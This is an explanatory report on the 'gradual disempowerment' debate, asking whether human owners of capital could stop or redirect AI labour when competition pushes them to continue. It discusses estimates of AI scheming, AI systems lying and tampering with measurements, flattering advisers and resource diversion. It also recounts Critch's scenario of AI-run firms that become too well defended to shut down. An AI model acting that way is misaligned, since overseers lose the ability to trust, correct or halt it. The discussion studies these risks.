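# Whether owners of capital will keep the ability to redirect AI labour when competition argues against stopping

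## What is claimed and what is disputed

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI systems take over work and decisions, without any sudden AI takeover. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk has dealt with faster events, such as someone using AI to build a weapon or an AI system with its own goals seizing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worked out the slow version at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Part of the debate that followed is about whether the people who own the companies and data centres could stop this process if they saw it happening, given that their rivals might carry on.

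In this report, an owner of capital is a person who holds property that earns income, such as shares, data centres or a whole company. The executives who manage that property are a separate group, though one person can belong to both. AI labour is work that AI systems do in place of people, including management and decision-making as well as writing code or answering customers. Redirecting AI labour means stopping it, slowing it or putting it to a different use.

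### The thesis of the 2025 paper

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people at all, even if often badly. People steer institutions openly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, because until now nothing else could do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In their example, a customer in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and she has money to spend mainly because somebody pays for her work too. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. So human wants drive most of the demand and human abilities drive most of the supply. Governments also depend on people. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks,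 and even a totalitarian state has to staff its police with humans who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can act with less regard for what those citizens want.

If AI labour replaces human labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and they have less influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Competition adds to the pressure to reduce human control, because a firm that insists on close human oversight would probably fall behind one that hands its decisions to faster systems, and states face the same pressure from other states. Losing influence in the economy also makes human influence harder to defend in politics and culture, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising.

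This scenario does not require an AI system to rebel. AI researchers use the term intent alignment when a system tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it works for. With one system and one principal, they also call this single-single alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that intent alignment is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment. One of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, likewise argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, wider forces could still deprive humans of control over the future.

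Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels. They do not measure how strong the competitive pressure would be, and much of the later dispute is about that.

### Two statements about owners

The thesis is more persuasive about people who live on wages than about people who live on dividends. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains the simplest form of the objection: if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income, and it goes to the humans who own the capital. Shareholders can keep their claim on profits even if wages fall to zero.

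Critics of the thesis claim that owners will still be human, that they will understand what their AI systems are bringing about, and that any owner who dislikes the result will be able to redirect the AI labour. They assume that AI systems will be intent-aligned well enough for people to readily prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements. They also assume that no powerful society will grant AI systems strong property rights before it has good grounds to trust them, and that no war will be so desperate that governments would accept a serious chance of destroying humanity. The critics concede that if one of these conditions failed, especially the one about alignment, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore.

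The reply is that owners' awareness of where things are heading does not settle much. An owner who has that awareness and full legal power to stop can still keep going on the grounds that "if we don't, someone else will". People who train the most capable AI models already talk this way about risks they say they take seriously. A chief executive who finds that her company is doing something harmful to stay competitive can shut down the department responsible, but if every competitor runs the same kind of department, most of the harm will continue.

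Competing owners are in an incentive trap, because each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if all held back. Holding back means giving up some AI capability, speed or use that a rival could take up. Owners can hold back without stopping completely, for instance by pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

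The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. The critics claim that owners can redirect AI labour if they want to, while the reply is about whether they will want to. Every owner could be able to stop on any given day, and yet none might ever think stopping the better choice.

### Four conditions inside one claim

For owners to be able to halt a slide into disempowerment, four things have to hold:

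1. The owners are human.
2. They know what their AI systems do.
3. Managers and AI systems carry out their orders.
4. They can afford to give the order.

Each can fail while the others hold. Human ownership could end through a change in the law, or because people choose to let AI systems run themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that effectively own themselves. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks this will be common, and he criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for assuming that a human will own, and so control, every AI system. Human ownership can end even if the owner knows exactly what the AI system does, because the owner may set it free on purpose.

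Even if humans still own every share, they can lose track of what AI labour is doing, because it may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow. Many shareholders today could not say what their companies did last week. Obedience is a separate problem, because an AI system may evade a well-informed owner's order, or executives whose bonuses are at stake may delay it until it no longer matters.

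Suppose a woman owns a freight company that AI systems manage entirely. Their honest reports tell her that the purchasing system is driving small suppliers out of business, which she never wanted. If she orders it to stop, it will stop that afternoon. But a rival company runs a similar system and will keep the cost advantage she gives up. Her customers will move to the rival, her company will shrink, and the suppliers will go under anyway. She has complete control over her AI labour, but competition leaves her no way to use it that would protect the suppliers at a loss she can bear.

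Some invented numbers show the structure. Two owners each decide whether to hold back or press on, and each cell lists the first owner's payoff, then the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Owner presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the owner gets 4 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If the rival presses on, the owner gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back. The owner therefore does better by pressing on, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Both already know every payoff in the table, so better information about the payoffs would not change what they do.

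The trap depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose an owner who holds back alone keeps 2 instead of 0, perhaps because she has loyal customers or a large lead. Holding back is then her better answer to a rival who presses on (2 against 1), and the trap in its strict form is gone. Whether competition prevents owners from stopping therefore depends on how much they lose by stopping.

Even in the milder case, the rival still collects 4 by carrying on. This illustrates the second of two claims that people often confuse when they say "if we don't, someone else will". The first is that an owner who stops loses money or position. The second is that stopping changes little, because others fill the gap. The replacement rate measures this second effect as the share of what one actor gives up that others then supply. If an owner withdraws 100 units of some harmful AI labour and rivals add 80, the replacement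 rate is 80%, and her sacrifice has removed 20 units. A billionaire might easily absorb the loss and still achieve almost nothing at a replacement rate near 100%. An owner deep in debt might go bankrupt by stopping even if nobody replaced her.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite a historical case, which they take from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and kept their property, but they lost power to entrepreneurs as a new form of capital grew faster than theirs. This shows that ownership alone is a weak guarantee of influence during rapid growth. The parallel with AI is loose, however, because the entrepreneurs were also human, so the case is not an example of humans as a whole losing influence.

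The two sides can agree about what owners are able to do and still expect different futures. The critics think owners will be able to bear what they lose by stopping, or will stop together, since only a few companies and states lead in AI. thezvi expects anyone who insists on staying in charge to lose to someone who doesn't.

### Which loss is in dispute

A second source of confusion is that "disempowerment" covers several outcomes. One is power concentration, in which a few humans keep control and most people lose it. Whoever owns the AI companies, or commands the state that regulates them, does very well. This is bad for nearly everyone, but it is different from all humans losing control.

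Kulveit and colleagues define relative disempowerment as a situation in which people are rich in absolute terms but have less and less influence over the economy. For example, an economy might start with an output of 100, all of it going to humans, and grow to 10,000 while human income doubles to 200. People could then buy twice as much as before, but their spending would direct only 2% of the economy. The rest might go into building computing infrastructure for purposes no person cares about. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standard falls, because humanity would no longer decide how its resources are used.

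Absolute disempowerment is worse because people can no longer meet their basic needs, even in an economy that appears wealthy by economic measures. This would happen mainly through higher prices. AI systems and people both need land, energy and raw materials, and AI-run businesses can outbid people for these resources if they use them more productively. In the example above, human income doubled. If food and energy prices rose fourfold over the same period, people could afford half as much of both as at the start. Supply chains that serve only humans might also decay as humans become a minor market.

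The participants are not all arguing about the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the worry about a small human elite, but they argue that power could pass to AI systems at the expense of humans generally, first in relative and then perhaps in absolute terms. thezvi doubts that humans would survive for long after losing control. The critics mostly accept that power concentration is likely, and some consider it the better-founded worry, but they reject the further claim that shareholders, presidents and chief executives would lose control as well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one person's estimate after a couple of days' work, and it is useful mainly for showing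 where the disagreement lies.

Some popular arguments therefore do not establish what they are meant to. Evidence that most workers will lose their bargaining power supports the prediction of power concentration, which the critics already accept. Evidence that shareholders will stay rich counts against absolute disempowerment for everyone, but not against relative disempowerment, because that prediction is about people who are rich.

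On relative disempowerment, the critics reasonably ask how the human share of income could fall to 2% if humans own all the capital and therefore receive all the income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers two possible answers. AI systems might acquire property and wages of their own, which would violate the condition that owners are human. Or imperfectly aligned systems might spend on their owners' behalf in ways the owners would not want, which would violate the condition that AI systems carry out orders.

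The incentive trap is another answer, and it leaves both of those conditions intact. Suppose an owner earns 100 a year and has to put 95 of it back into AI capacity just to keep up with rivals who do the same. She still formally owns everything, but she chooses what happens to only 5 of the 100 because competition determines the rest. A critic can fairly respond that she is only postponing her choice and can spend the whole fortune once the race is over, which is true if the race ends while she still has a fortune.

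## The case that owners will keep control of AI labour

Critics who expect owners to stay in control assume that AI systems are broadly honest, humans still hold the property, and no great power is fighting for its survival. The critic who set out these assumptions in most detail thinks they are somewhat more likely to hold than to fail. If any of them failed, this critic expects catastrophe in many ways besides gradual disempowerment.

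### The three assumptions

The assumption that developers can readily prevent gross lying has to hold for later systems too, including those that AI systems help to build. Some gross lying would still happen, as it does in companies now. The critic imagines an AI "police" that keeps it rare and has enough public support to stay in place.

The critic also roughly estimates the chance that this fails. There is perhaps a 20% chance that AI systems able to replace humans will scheme, meaning they pretend to share their developers' aims while working towards their own. Even without scheming, there is perhaps a 10% chance that they lie grossly and tamper with measurements despite some effort by developers to prevent it. If the 10% applies to the 80% of cases without scheming, it adds 8 points, for a 28% chance that the honesty assumption fails. These are guesses, but they come from someone defending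 the position. Competition could make failure more likely, since a developer can trade some honesty for performance and a government can cut the budget of an AI police force that slows growth.

The property assumption allows AI systems to run entire companies, as long as humans own what those companies earn. A few weak states might grant AI systems more than this. The critic thinks that would matter little if humans who want to keep control hold most of the AI capacity.

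The critic admits that ruling out a desperate war may assume the conclusion. A state might attack because it fears falling behind a rival in AI. But the critic thinks such a war would be a catastrophe whether or not people had been losing influence beforehand.

The claim that owners will keep control follows quickly from these assumptions. If AI systems cannot hold property, the owners are human, and if the systems are honest and intent-aligned, an owner can find out what they are doing and change it. The assumptions help only a little with the competitive pressure against stopping them. Without a desperate war, stopping them would not lead to military defeat, but the owner may still lose her customers.

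### Owners who do not pay attention

Shareholders have never needed to watch their companies closely to profit from them, because companies mostly do what serves their shareholders. The critics expect AI-run companies to work the same way. The surplus would go to shareholders, who could spend it on art or, in one critic's example, on filling the world with happy lizards. Shareholders would lose out along with everybody else only if owning a company no longer meant receiving its profits. The same critic cannot think of a likely cause for this, except perhaps a very aggressive anti-capitalist state.

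This is good evidence that owners will keep their income, but weaker evidence that they will keep control, because a company can raise its share price in ways that hurt its own shareholders. It may pollute a river that one shareholder lives beside, overcharge another who is a locked-in customer, or ruin a rival in which another owns shares. These shareholders still receive dividends, but that does not mean they could get the company to stop.

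The protection is also narrow. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser to help them. Another replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much. If so, the people who can invest benefit, which is a step towards power concentration.

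### Asking AI for advice

Intent-aligned AI would give owners a cheap and very capable adviser that does not try to mislead them. Before changing how a company is run, its directors could ask the AI what would happen under each arrangement. If it predicted that all humans would eventually lose control under one arrangement, they would choose another. They could do this purely out of self-interest, since directors and shareholders want to keep their own power and will vote accordingly. Some critics think this would be enough to leave some humans in charge even if rivals never agreed on anything.

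The critics' argument does not depend on humans making the day-to-day decisions. thezvi expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily until AI systems control the future, even if developers solve the problem of aligning AI with its user. The critics reply that an owner can delegate decisions and still keep the proceeds, as a rich man does when he lets a fund manager choose his investments. Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, even thinks that refusing to let well-aligned AI systems decide could be a grave mistake, because he considers humans selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

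Good advice only helps people who want it. Political leaders can already appoint competent advisers, but they regularly appoint bad ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this the conservation of wisdom, meaning that an AI system that serves people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. An owner may prefer to avoid causing trouble, or not to think too hard about a belief she cherishes. An AI system that goes along with this may still count as intent-aligned, even if what she wants ruins her.

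An owner's wishes may also conflict. Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, point out that alignment is a relation between an AI system and the humans it serves, so what it means depends on what those humans are like. If parts of a person or an organisation want different things, "what the human wants" could mean what each part wants or the outcome of whatever procedure they use to settle the matter. Suppose an owner wants to stay ahead of her rivals this year and also wants her grandchildren to live in a world that people run. If she cannot have both, an AI adviser can change her choice by dwelling on one consequence more than the other. An adviser that always favoured her long-term wishes would probably be good for her, but it would be steering her, and she would be less clearly in control.

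Truthful advice might also become hard to buy. Davidson describes a scenario in which customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and developers stop offering truthful systems because those make the developers look bad. Eventually even the developers' own leaders have no truthful model to consult. He thinks the scenario is coherent but does not consider it a major threat. AI systems have to be truthful wherever someone can check the results, and that truthfulness may carry over to subjects where nobody can. Companies could also keep truthful models for internal use, so the owners of AI companies would probably be the last to lose access to them.

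A bigger difficulty is that some problems can be solved only if several owners act. If half of the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to stop a race to the bottom on human oversight, but the other half think the idea is stupid, the race will continue. The critics can answer that people who ignore good advice merely lose influence to people who take it. If only 1% of humans listened, human influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but it would not disappear. This is a fair point about how influence is divided among people, but it does not make a treaty work when half of the parties refuse to join.

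### Copying the winning strategy

The critics' idea that careless people lose only a share of their influence owes much to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

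Suppose humans with aligned AI systems control 99% of the world's computers, land and minerals, and unaligned AI systems control the other 1%. If the assumption holds, the humans can invest and expand in all the ways the unaligned systems can, and they should end up with about 99% of the future. They will do worse if they also spend on other things. In Christiano's example, the humans put only a tenth of their resources into gaining influence, while the unaligned systems put in everything. The ratio is then 9.9 to 1, so the unaligned share grows from 1% to roughly a tenth. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, and the majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers.

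The critics reason the same way about rival companies. If one company lets its AI systems grow as fast as they can, another can let its own systems do exactly the same things but instruct them to let humans decide what happens to the proceeds. The critics think this instruction would put the second company at very little disadvantage.

Christiano explained in the comments under his post that he meant strategy-stealing as a premise someone might adopt for the sake of an argument, not as a finding. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and owners could make that mistake.

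In the same comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI system that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out her true goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. He added that unaligned systems could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the user need not give detailed orders, such as to start a car company. She can tell the system to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai responded that Christiano had earlier described safe AI systems as following much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano answered that those narrow systems were only a step in training, and that the system people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI. This plan may work, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build such a system.

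### Why the people at the top would lose power

Davidson doubts that leaders would lose power along with everybody else. By his count, dozens of people control the countries and companies that lead in AI. If their AI systems are aligned, he cannot see why they would compete so hard, or let their culture drift so far, that they lost their own power. They could ask a truthful AI system where things were heading, and they would have strong selfish reasons to change course. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single encounter. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed on their behalf, then take control of the resources.

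One objection is that leaders control their institutions less than Davidson supposes. Officials may end up rubber-stamping the decisions of AI systems that serve the state as an institution. If the systems instead serve the president personally, the republic is becoming a dictatorship, and both citizens and the state would resist. Davidson replies by asking why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

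The British monarchy shows that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real control. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the state uses them. But English kings noticed that they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. In their struggles with Parliament, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This history gives little support to the idea that leaders will lose power without resisting.

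Leaders might also agree to give up power later in exchange for power now. For example, someone could be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over the estate. Each leader who accepts such a deal gains a short-term advantage, which pressures the others to accept one too. Davidson replies that a leader could instead leave everything to an AI system that represents her interests. He is right if such a system performs as well as the alternatives, but if it is slower or more expensive, competition may make it hard for her to choose it.

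### The demand for a concrete story

The critics complain that the whole process remains vague, and they ask for a concrete example that shows the outcome is possible. The example could be a caricature as long as every step was plausible. It would have to end with AI systems spreading through space in pursuit of values that no human endorses, while the remaining humans starve. An ending with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge would not count, because that is power concentration. The example would also have to explain how shareholders lost their purchasing power, and why no politician wins office by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods.

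Davidson himself made a serious attempt to describe how competition could lead owners to lose control of AI labour. In his scenario, about twenty companies across several geopolitical blocs compete to train the most capable AI models, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. AI systems that divert some resources to their own aims give their users a competitive advantage, so people adopt them and come to believe the diversion is fine. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce. The leaders do not stop this, because there are hundreds of them, they are in no danger of dying, and many now hold an ideology that denies any real loss.

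Davidson found his story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely. The story depends on AI systems that do not do what their users want. He also sketches a version with aligned AI, in which the systems' flattery keeps everyone from hearing the truth, but he is not sure that aligned AI would leave people so poorly informed. Neither version, then, quite meets the critics' demand.

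No one has given a detailed account of how owners would lose control of AI labour, which is some evidence that they will keep it. The evidence is probably weak, because people often fail to foresee how competition will turn out. One defender of the view that owners will lose control compares the situation to playing chess against a master, where a beginner can be confident of losing without knowing how. The missing account still counts for something, because a chess master is trying to win, whereas the critics are asking about AI systems that are not trying to beat anyone.

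### Power concentration as the expected result

The critics do not find their forecast of power concentration comforting, and the one who set out the three assumptions calls it scary. Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups could produce the most extreme concentration. He also thinks market competition could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, while elites let it happen.

Another critic finds it fairly plausible that more than half of all people will die in conflicts during the transition to very powerful AI, but still expects some humans to stay in control. The critic estimates that feeding all humans currently costs about 1% of economic output, and argues that the people in control could therefore cheaply keep everyone else alive. But they would have to want to, and the people they fed would have little power to make them do it.

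### What the critics say about the incentive trap

Most of these arguments are about whether owners can keep their power, not whether they would use it to stop a profitable harm. Even if an honest AI adviser explains the incentive trap perfectly to the owner of the freight company, she will still lose customers if she orders her purchasing system to spare the small suppliers. The adviser can change her decision only by finding a new option, such as an agreement with her rival that both can trust. Some critics expect AI systems to be good at finding such agreements, but nobody yet knows how much the agreements would cost to make and enforce.

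Strategy-stealing does not help an owner stop her AI purchasing system from squeezing suppliers, because to match her rival she has to let it squeeze them just as hard as the rival's does. She keeps her market share and can decide later what to do with the money, but the suppliers will be gone by then.

The critics can therefore answer the fear that competition will eventually take everything from every human. Owners can keep competing with aligned AI and retain the right to decide what happens to the proceeds, provided that keeping this right takes few resources and the race does not destroy what they wanted the proceeds for. The critics have a much weaker answer for an owner who wants to stop a harm during the race, where they mostly rely on a small number of leaders agreeing with each other. Davidson thinks such agreement would be fairly easy but calls his view a guess, and the critic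 who set out the three assumptions admits to not specialising in coordination problems.

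## The case that competition takes away the choice

Critics of the disempowerment thesis have little to offer an owner who wants to stop a harm while competition continues, and the thesis's defenders begin their case there. One defender, who helped to write the 2025 paper, grants much of what the critics assume. This defender thinks developers will probably manage to prevent gross lying, and does not rest the thesis on a world war. But in this account, companies do much of their harm without lying, by pursuing profit ruthlessly and choosing carefully which true things to tell people. The worst harm comes from many companies doing this at once, so no single chief executive can end it.

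Another defender's main example is the leaders of the top AI companies, who carry on despite the risks they acknowledge. If knowing the risks and having the authority to stop were enough, these leaders would have stopped. The same defender doubts that honest AI advisers would change much, arguing that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, is not going to recommend a pause to Anthropic's staff even if pausing were right. Climate scientists have given governments honest warnings for decades, and governments still do too little.

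The critic who set out the three assumptions thinks the climate reports are much less gloomy than this, and asks why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard. It's a good question, but much of today's prosperity needed no agreement between firms. Competition between bakers gives people cheap bread because a baker earns more by serving people better. The thesis is about an economy in which serving people is no longer the most profitable thing for firms to do.

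The defender who cites the AI companies estimates a roughly 40% chance of either gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration and a loss of democracy. Because the estimate combines these outcomes, it doesn't show whether owners would lose control along with everyone else.

### Four ways a rival can matter

People who say "if we don't, someone else will" may have any of four mechanisms in mind: loss, futility, selection and delegation. The businesses in the examples below are imaginary.

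An owner who holds back in using AI loses customers and capital. For example, the owner of an insurance company might insist that a person read every claim her AI system would reject. If a rival skips this review and sells the same policy for less, her customers leave when their policies are up for renewal, and her bank stops lending to her.

The replacement rate measures how futile a refusal is. Suppose the owner of an advertising agency can easily afford to lose a client, and refuses to let her AI systems write gambling advertisements aimed at people in debt. The client goes to another agency, and a week later the same people see much the same advertisement. Her refusal has changed almost nothing, though she has lost little by it. Nobody has forced her to do anything, and she may still refuse because she doesn't want to be the one who does it, but she can no longer believe that refusing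 protects anyone.

Selection can change an industry even if every owner feels free. Suppose half of a country's hotels belong to people who like employing staff and automate slowly, and the rest to people who automate as fast as they can. If the slow hotels grow by 2% a year and the fast ones by 10%, the slow owners' share of the business falls from half to less than a fifth after twenty years, even if none of them goes bankrupt or changes her mind.

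An owner who delegates gives up the decision itself. Suppose a grain trader prefers to approve each purchase, which takes her an hour. Her rivals' AI systems answer sellers within seconds, so the grain is often sold before she decides. She lets her own system buy up to a weekly limit, and later a monthly one. With each step, she knows less about what stopping the system would interrupt.

Delegation is the strongest objection to the critics' position. An owner who would lose by stopping, or would achieve nothing by it, can still choose whether to stop, even if she always carries on. Once she has delegated enough decisions, she may no longer get that choice. The critics reply that she can delegate the decisions and keep the proceeds, but this protects her only while she can tell how much she should be receiving.

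### Marx and the rule of none

The argument is much older than AI. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx described employers who worked adults and children to exhaustion, and wrote that this did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. He argued that under free competition the laws of capitalist production act on each capitalist as "external coercive laws".

A footnote in the same chapter describes how, in 1863, twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to deal with evils in their own trade, such as the long hours that children worked. The firms deplored these evils but thought no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. The owners were human, they knew what went on in their workshops, and their managers would have obeyed them, but none of them could stop alone. They didn't lose their property, though,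 and Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year. The case supports the claim that competition can leave a single owner without a real choice, but not the claim that it ruins owners as a class.

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, questions whether owning a factory gives anyone control over labour. On her account, a machine becomes capital only when investors fund it because they expect a profit. In the American rust belt of the 1980s, factories closed because investors expected too little profit from them, even though the machines could make as much as before. Owners don't control these expectations, so their power over labour depends partly on other investors' guesses about the future.

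Investors as a group are not in charge either. They compete, have no procedure for making decisions together, and want different things. Some have money in renewable energy and would gain from climate policies that others oppose. In Cordelli's words, "The mode of investment rules, not the investors." She argues that if investors have no reasonable long-run alternative to cutting labour costs, workers are not subject to the investors' whim, because market competition binds the investors too.

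A data centre owner's authority over the AI labour inside it depends on funding that investors and lenders can withdraw. If she orders her systems to give up a profitable but harmful line of work, her company's share price may fall and its lenders may charge more. Eventually she might still own the chips but be unable to afford to run them. The argument is weaker for a founder who holds most of the votes and large cash reserves, since he can ignore other investors for years.

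On this argument, investors could lose control without getting poorer. Cordelli objects that people lose joint control over their future, which she thinks would be bad even if the results were good. She imagines a machine that makes the big decisions in someone's life reliably, openly and for good reasons. The person still couldn't see her life as her own work. Rich owners in an economy that nobody steers would be in much the same position.

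### The production web

Neither Marx nor Cordelli tells the story the critics ask for, in which even the owners end up powerless and starving. A better candidate is the "production web" in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch, an AI researcher, tells it roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job.
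2. Firms that keep human decision-making fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, in some cases including the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms negotiate faster and more creatively, and they begin to trade with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities. With robot factories added, they no longer need anything from firms outside the group.
4. One of them builds an engineering assistant, which also improves the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
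5. The firms sell people a wealth of cheap goods. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Worried board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. It is hard to bring a legal case, because competition law looks at the welfare of consumers, and consumers are doing very well.
7. People finally become certain that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down.
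8. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then changes the details and reaches the same ending. In one version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are spending and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments can't carry one out without a civil war.

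He compares such processes to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away. If the economy works like this, a conscientious owner who drops out only changes who takes the next step.

The production web ends as the critics demanded, with no shareholder or dictator in charge. The problem is how it gets there. The firms aim, loosely, at "maximizing production", and their actual objectives are opaque because developers tuned the software on whatever produced good business results. Several readers asked why a company would have such an aim if its AI systems served its shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food for the shareholders as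 it had to build factories.

Critch answered that the board would have told the system to stop checking in. Regular meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels more and more of them. The system may warn that it will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board does this while wishing the others would stop. Critch also sees alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If a system preserved 99.99% of what its owner cared about at each decision, the fraction left after a million decisions would have more than forty zeros after the decimal point.

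That calculation assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. An owner who reviewed and corrected the system every month would lose far less. The readers also fairly objected to the word "aligned", since a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what she really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Critch has therefore given a good reason to think that competition would make AI less honest and obedient than the critics assume, but he has not shown how owners would lose everything if their AI stayed honest and obedient.

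The story also depends on a very efficient economy. One reviewer of Critch's post pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against firms that replace all their staff. Both would slow the process and give owners and governments more time to notice it.

### What happened to the landowners

Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues against the idea that humanity could live comfortably as a rentier class on top of an AI economy, and sets out in full the comparison with the landed aristocracy. The landowners' decline is surprising because they also controlled the political system, and because factories, railways and canals needed enormous investment. They lost their dominance even in countries where the change was peaceful.

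Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital, as industrialisation did, perhaps including AI systems and computing power. Owners of the old kinds may not switch in time, because switching is costly and the new kinds are hard to understand.

Landowners could in theory have bought a stake in every new industry. But most of the growth went to new firms, and an investor who holds shares only in established firms misses it. Many of the new firms also needed little outside money. An industrialist could buy one mill with a small loan and pay for the next out of its profits. Index funds today also miss some growth, because nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

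Landlords also struggled to capture what industrialists earned. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus. But they didn't know what a factory on that field would earn. The industrialist did, and kept much of the surplus. Millidge argues that independent AI agents would keep some of what they earn for the same reason, even if humans owned all the capital at the start. He adds that managers know and control more than shareholders do, and that AI managers would widen this gap.

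These leaks compound because newcomers invest what they gain. Millidge concludes that the original owners can keep their share only if they capture all of the new value. This is true, but how quickly their share falls depends on the size of the leak. If newcomers take 1% of the return on the original owners' capital each time the economy doubles, the owners' share takes about 138 doublings to fall by half, which is too slow to threaten them. If newcomers take 50%, it falls by half in fewer than three doublings. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today, but he gives no measurement of this figure, on which the argument depends heavily.

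Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued about whether the aristocrats really lost. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that people notice only the families that survived and forget the French royals, the Qing dynasty and everyone who lost land to reform or revolution. Perhaps 3 to 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people were nobles in the eighteenth century, and one reader doubted that many of their heirs still live off land rents. Nobody had figures for what happened to a typical family. When nobles lost their property, a state or an army often took it, so competition between owners was at most part of the cause.

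Another reader noted that aristocrats were individuals, with no common interest in stopping industry. Many gained from it, and some became industrialists. This fits the incentive trap well, since each could do better by going along with industry even as the class lost its dominance.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the opposite forecast. If AI does all the work of investing and everyone has an equally good AI adviser, then everyone earns the same rate of return and nobody's share of total wealth shrinks. But this assumes that everyone can buy the same assets and is willing to invest in whatever pays best, so it does not apply to an owner who holds back.

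### From a trapped owner to a poor one

These arguments make it plausible that an owner often can't stop a harm by herself. It is much harder to explain how she would lose her property, or how her money would stop buying what she needs, because she still gets paid when competition keeps her from stopping the harm.

In Marx's account, bigger capitalists absorb the ones who lose. The losers' property passes to other humans, so the result is power concentration, which the critics already expect. With fewer owners left, they may even find it easier to agree to stop. Cordelli's argument has a similar limit. When investors change their minds, an owner's assets can become worthless, but the investors who bought something better get richer.

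Millidge describes how wealth could pass entirely from humans to AI agents, but only if the agents can keep what they earn. If they can't, the newcomers who capture the new value are human founders. He concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build independent agents instead of ones that follow human wishes. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or a slow increase in autonomy under economic pressure. One of his readers replied that if aligned AI were competitive, humans would probably keep most of the capital. The reader compared this to aristocrats who own a given share of the capital and also have the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. This seems right if the AI really is aligned and competitive.

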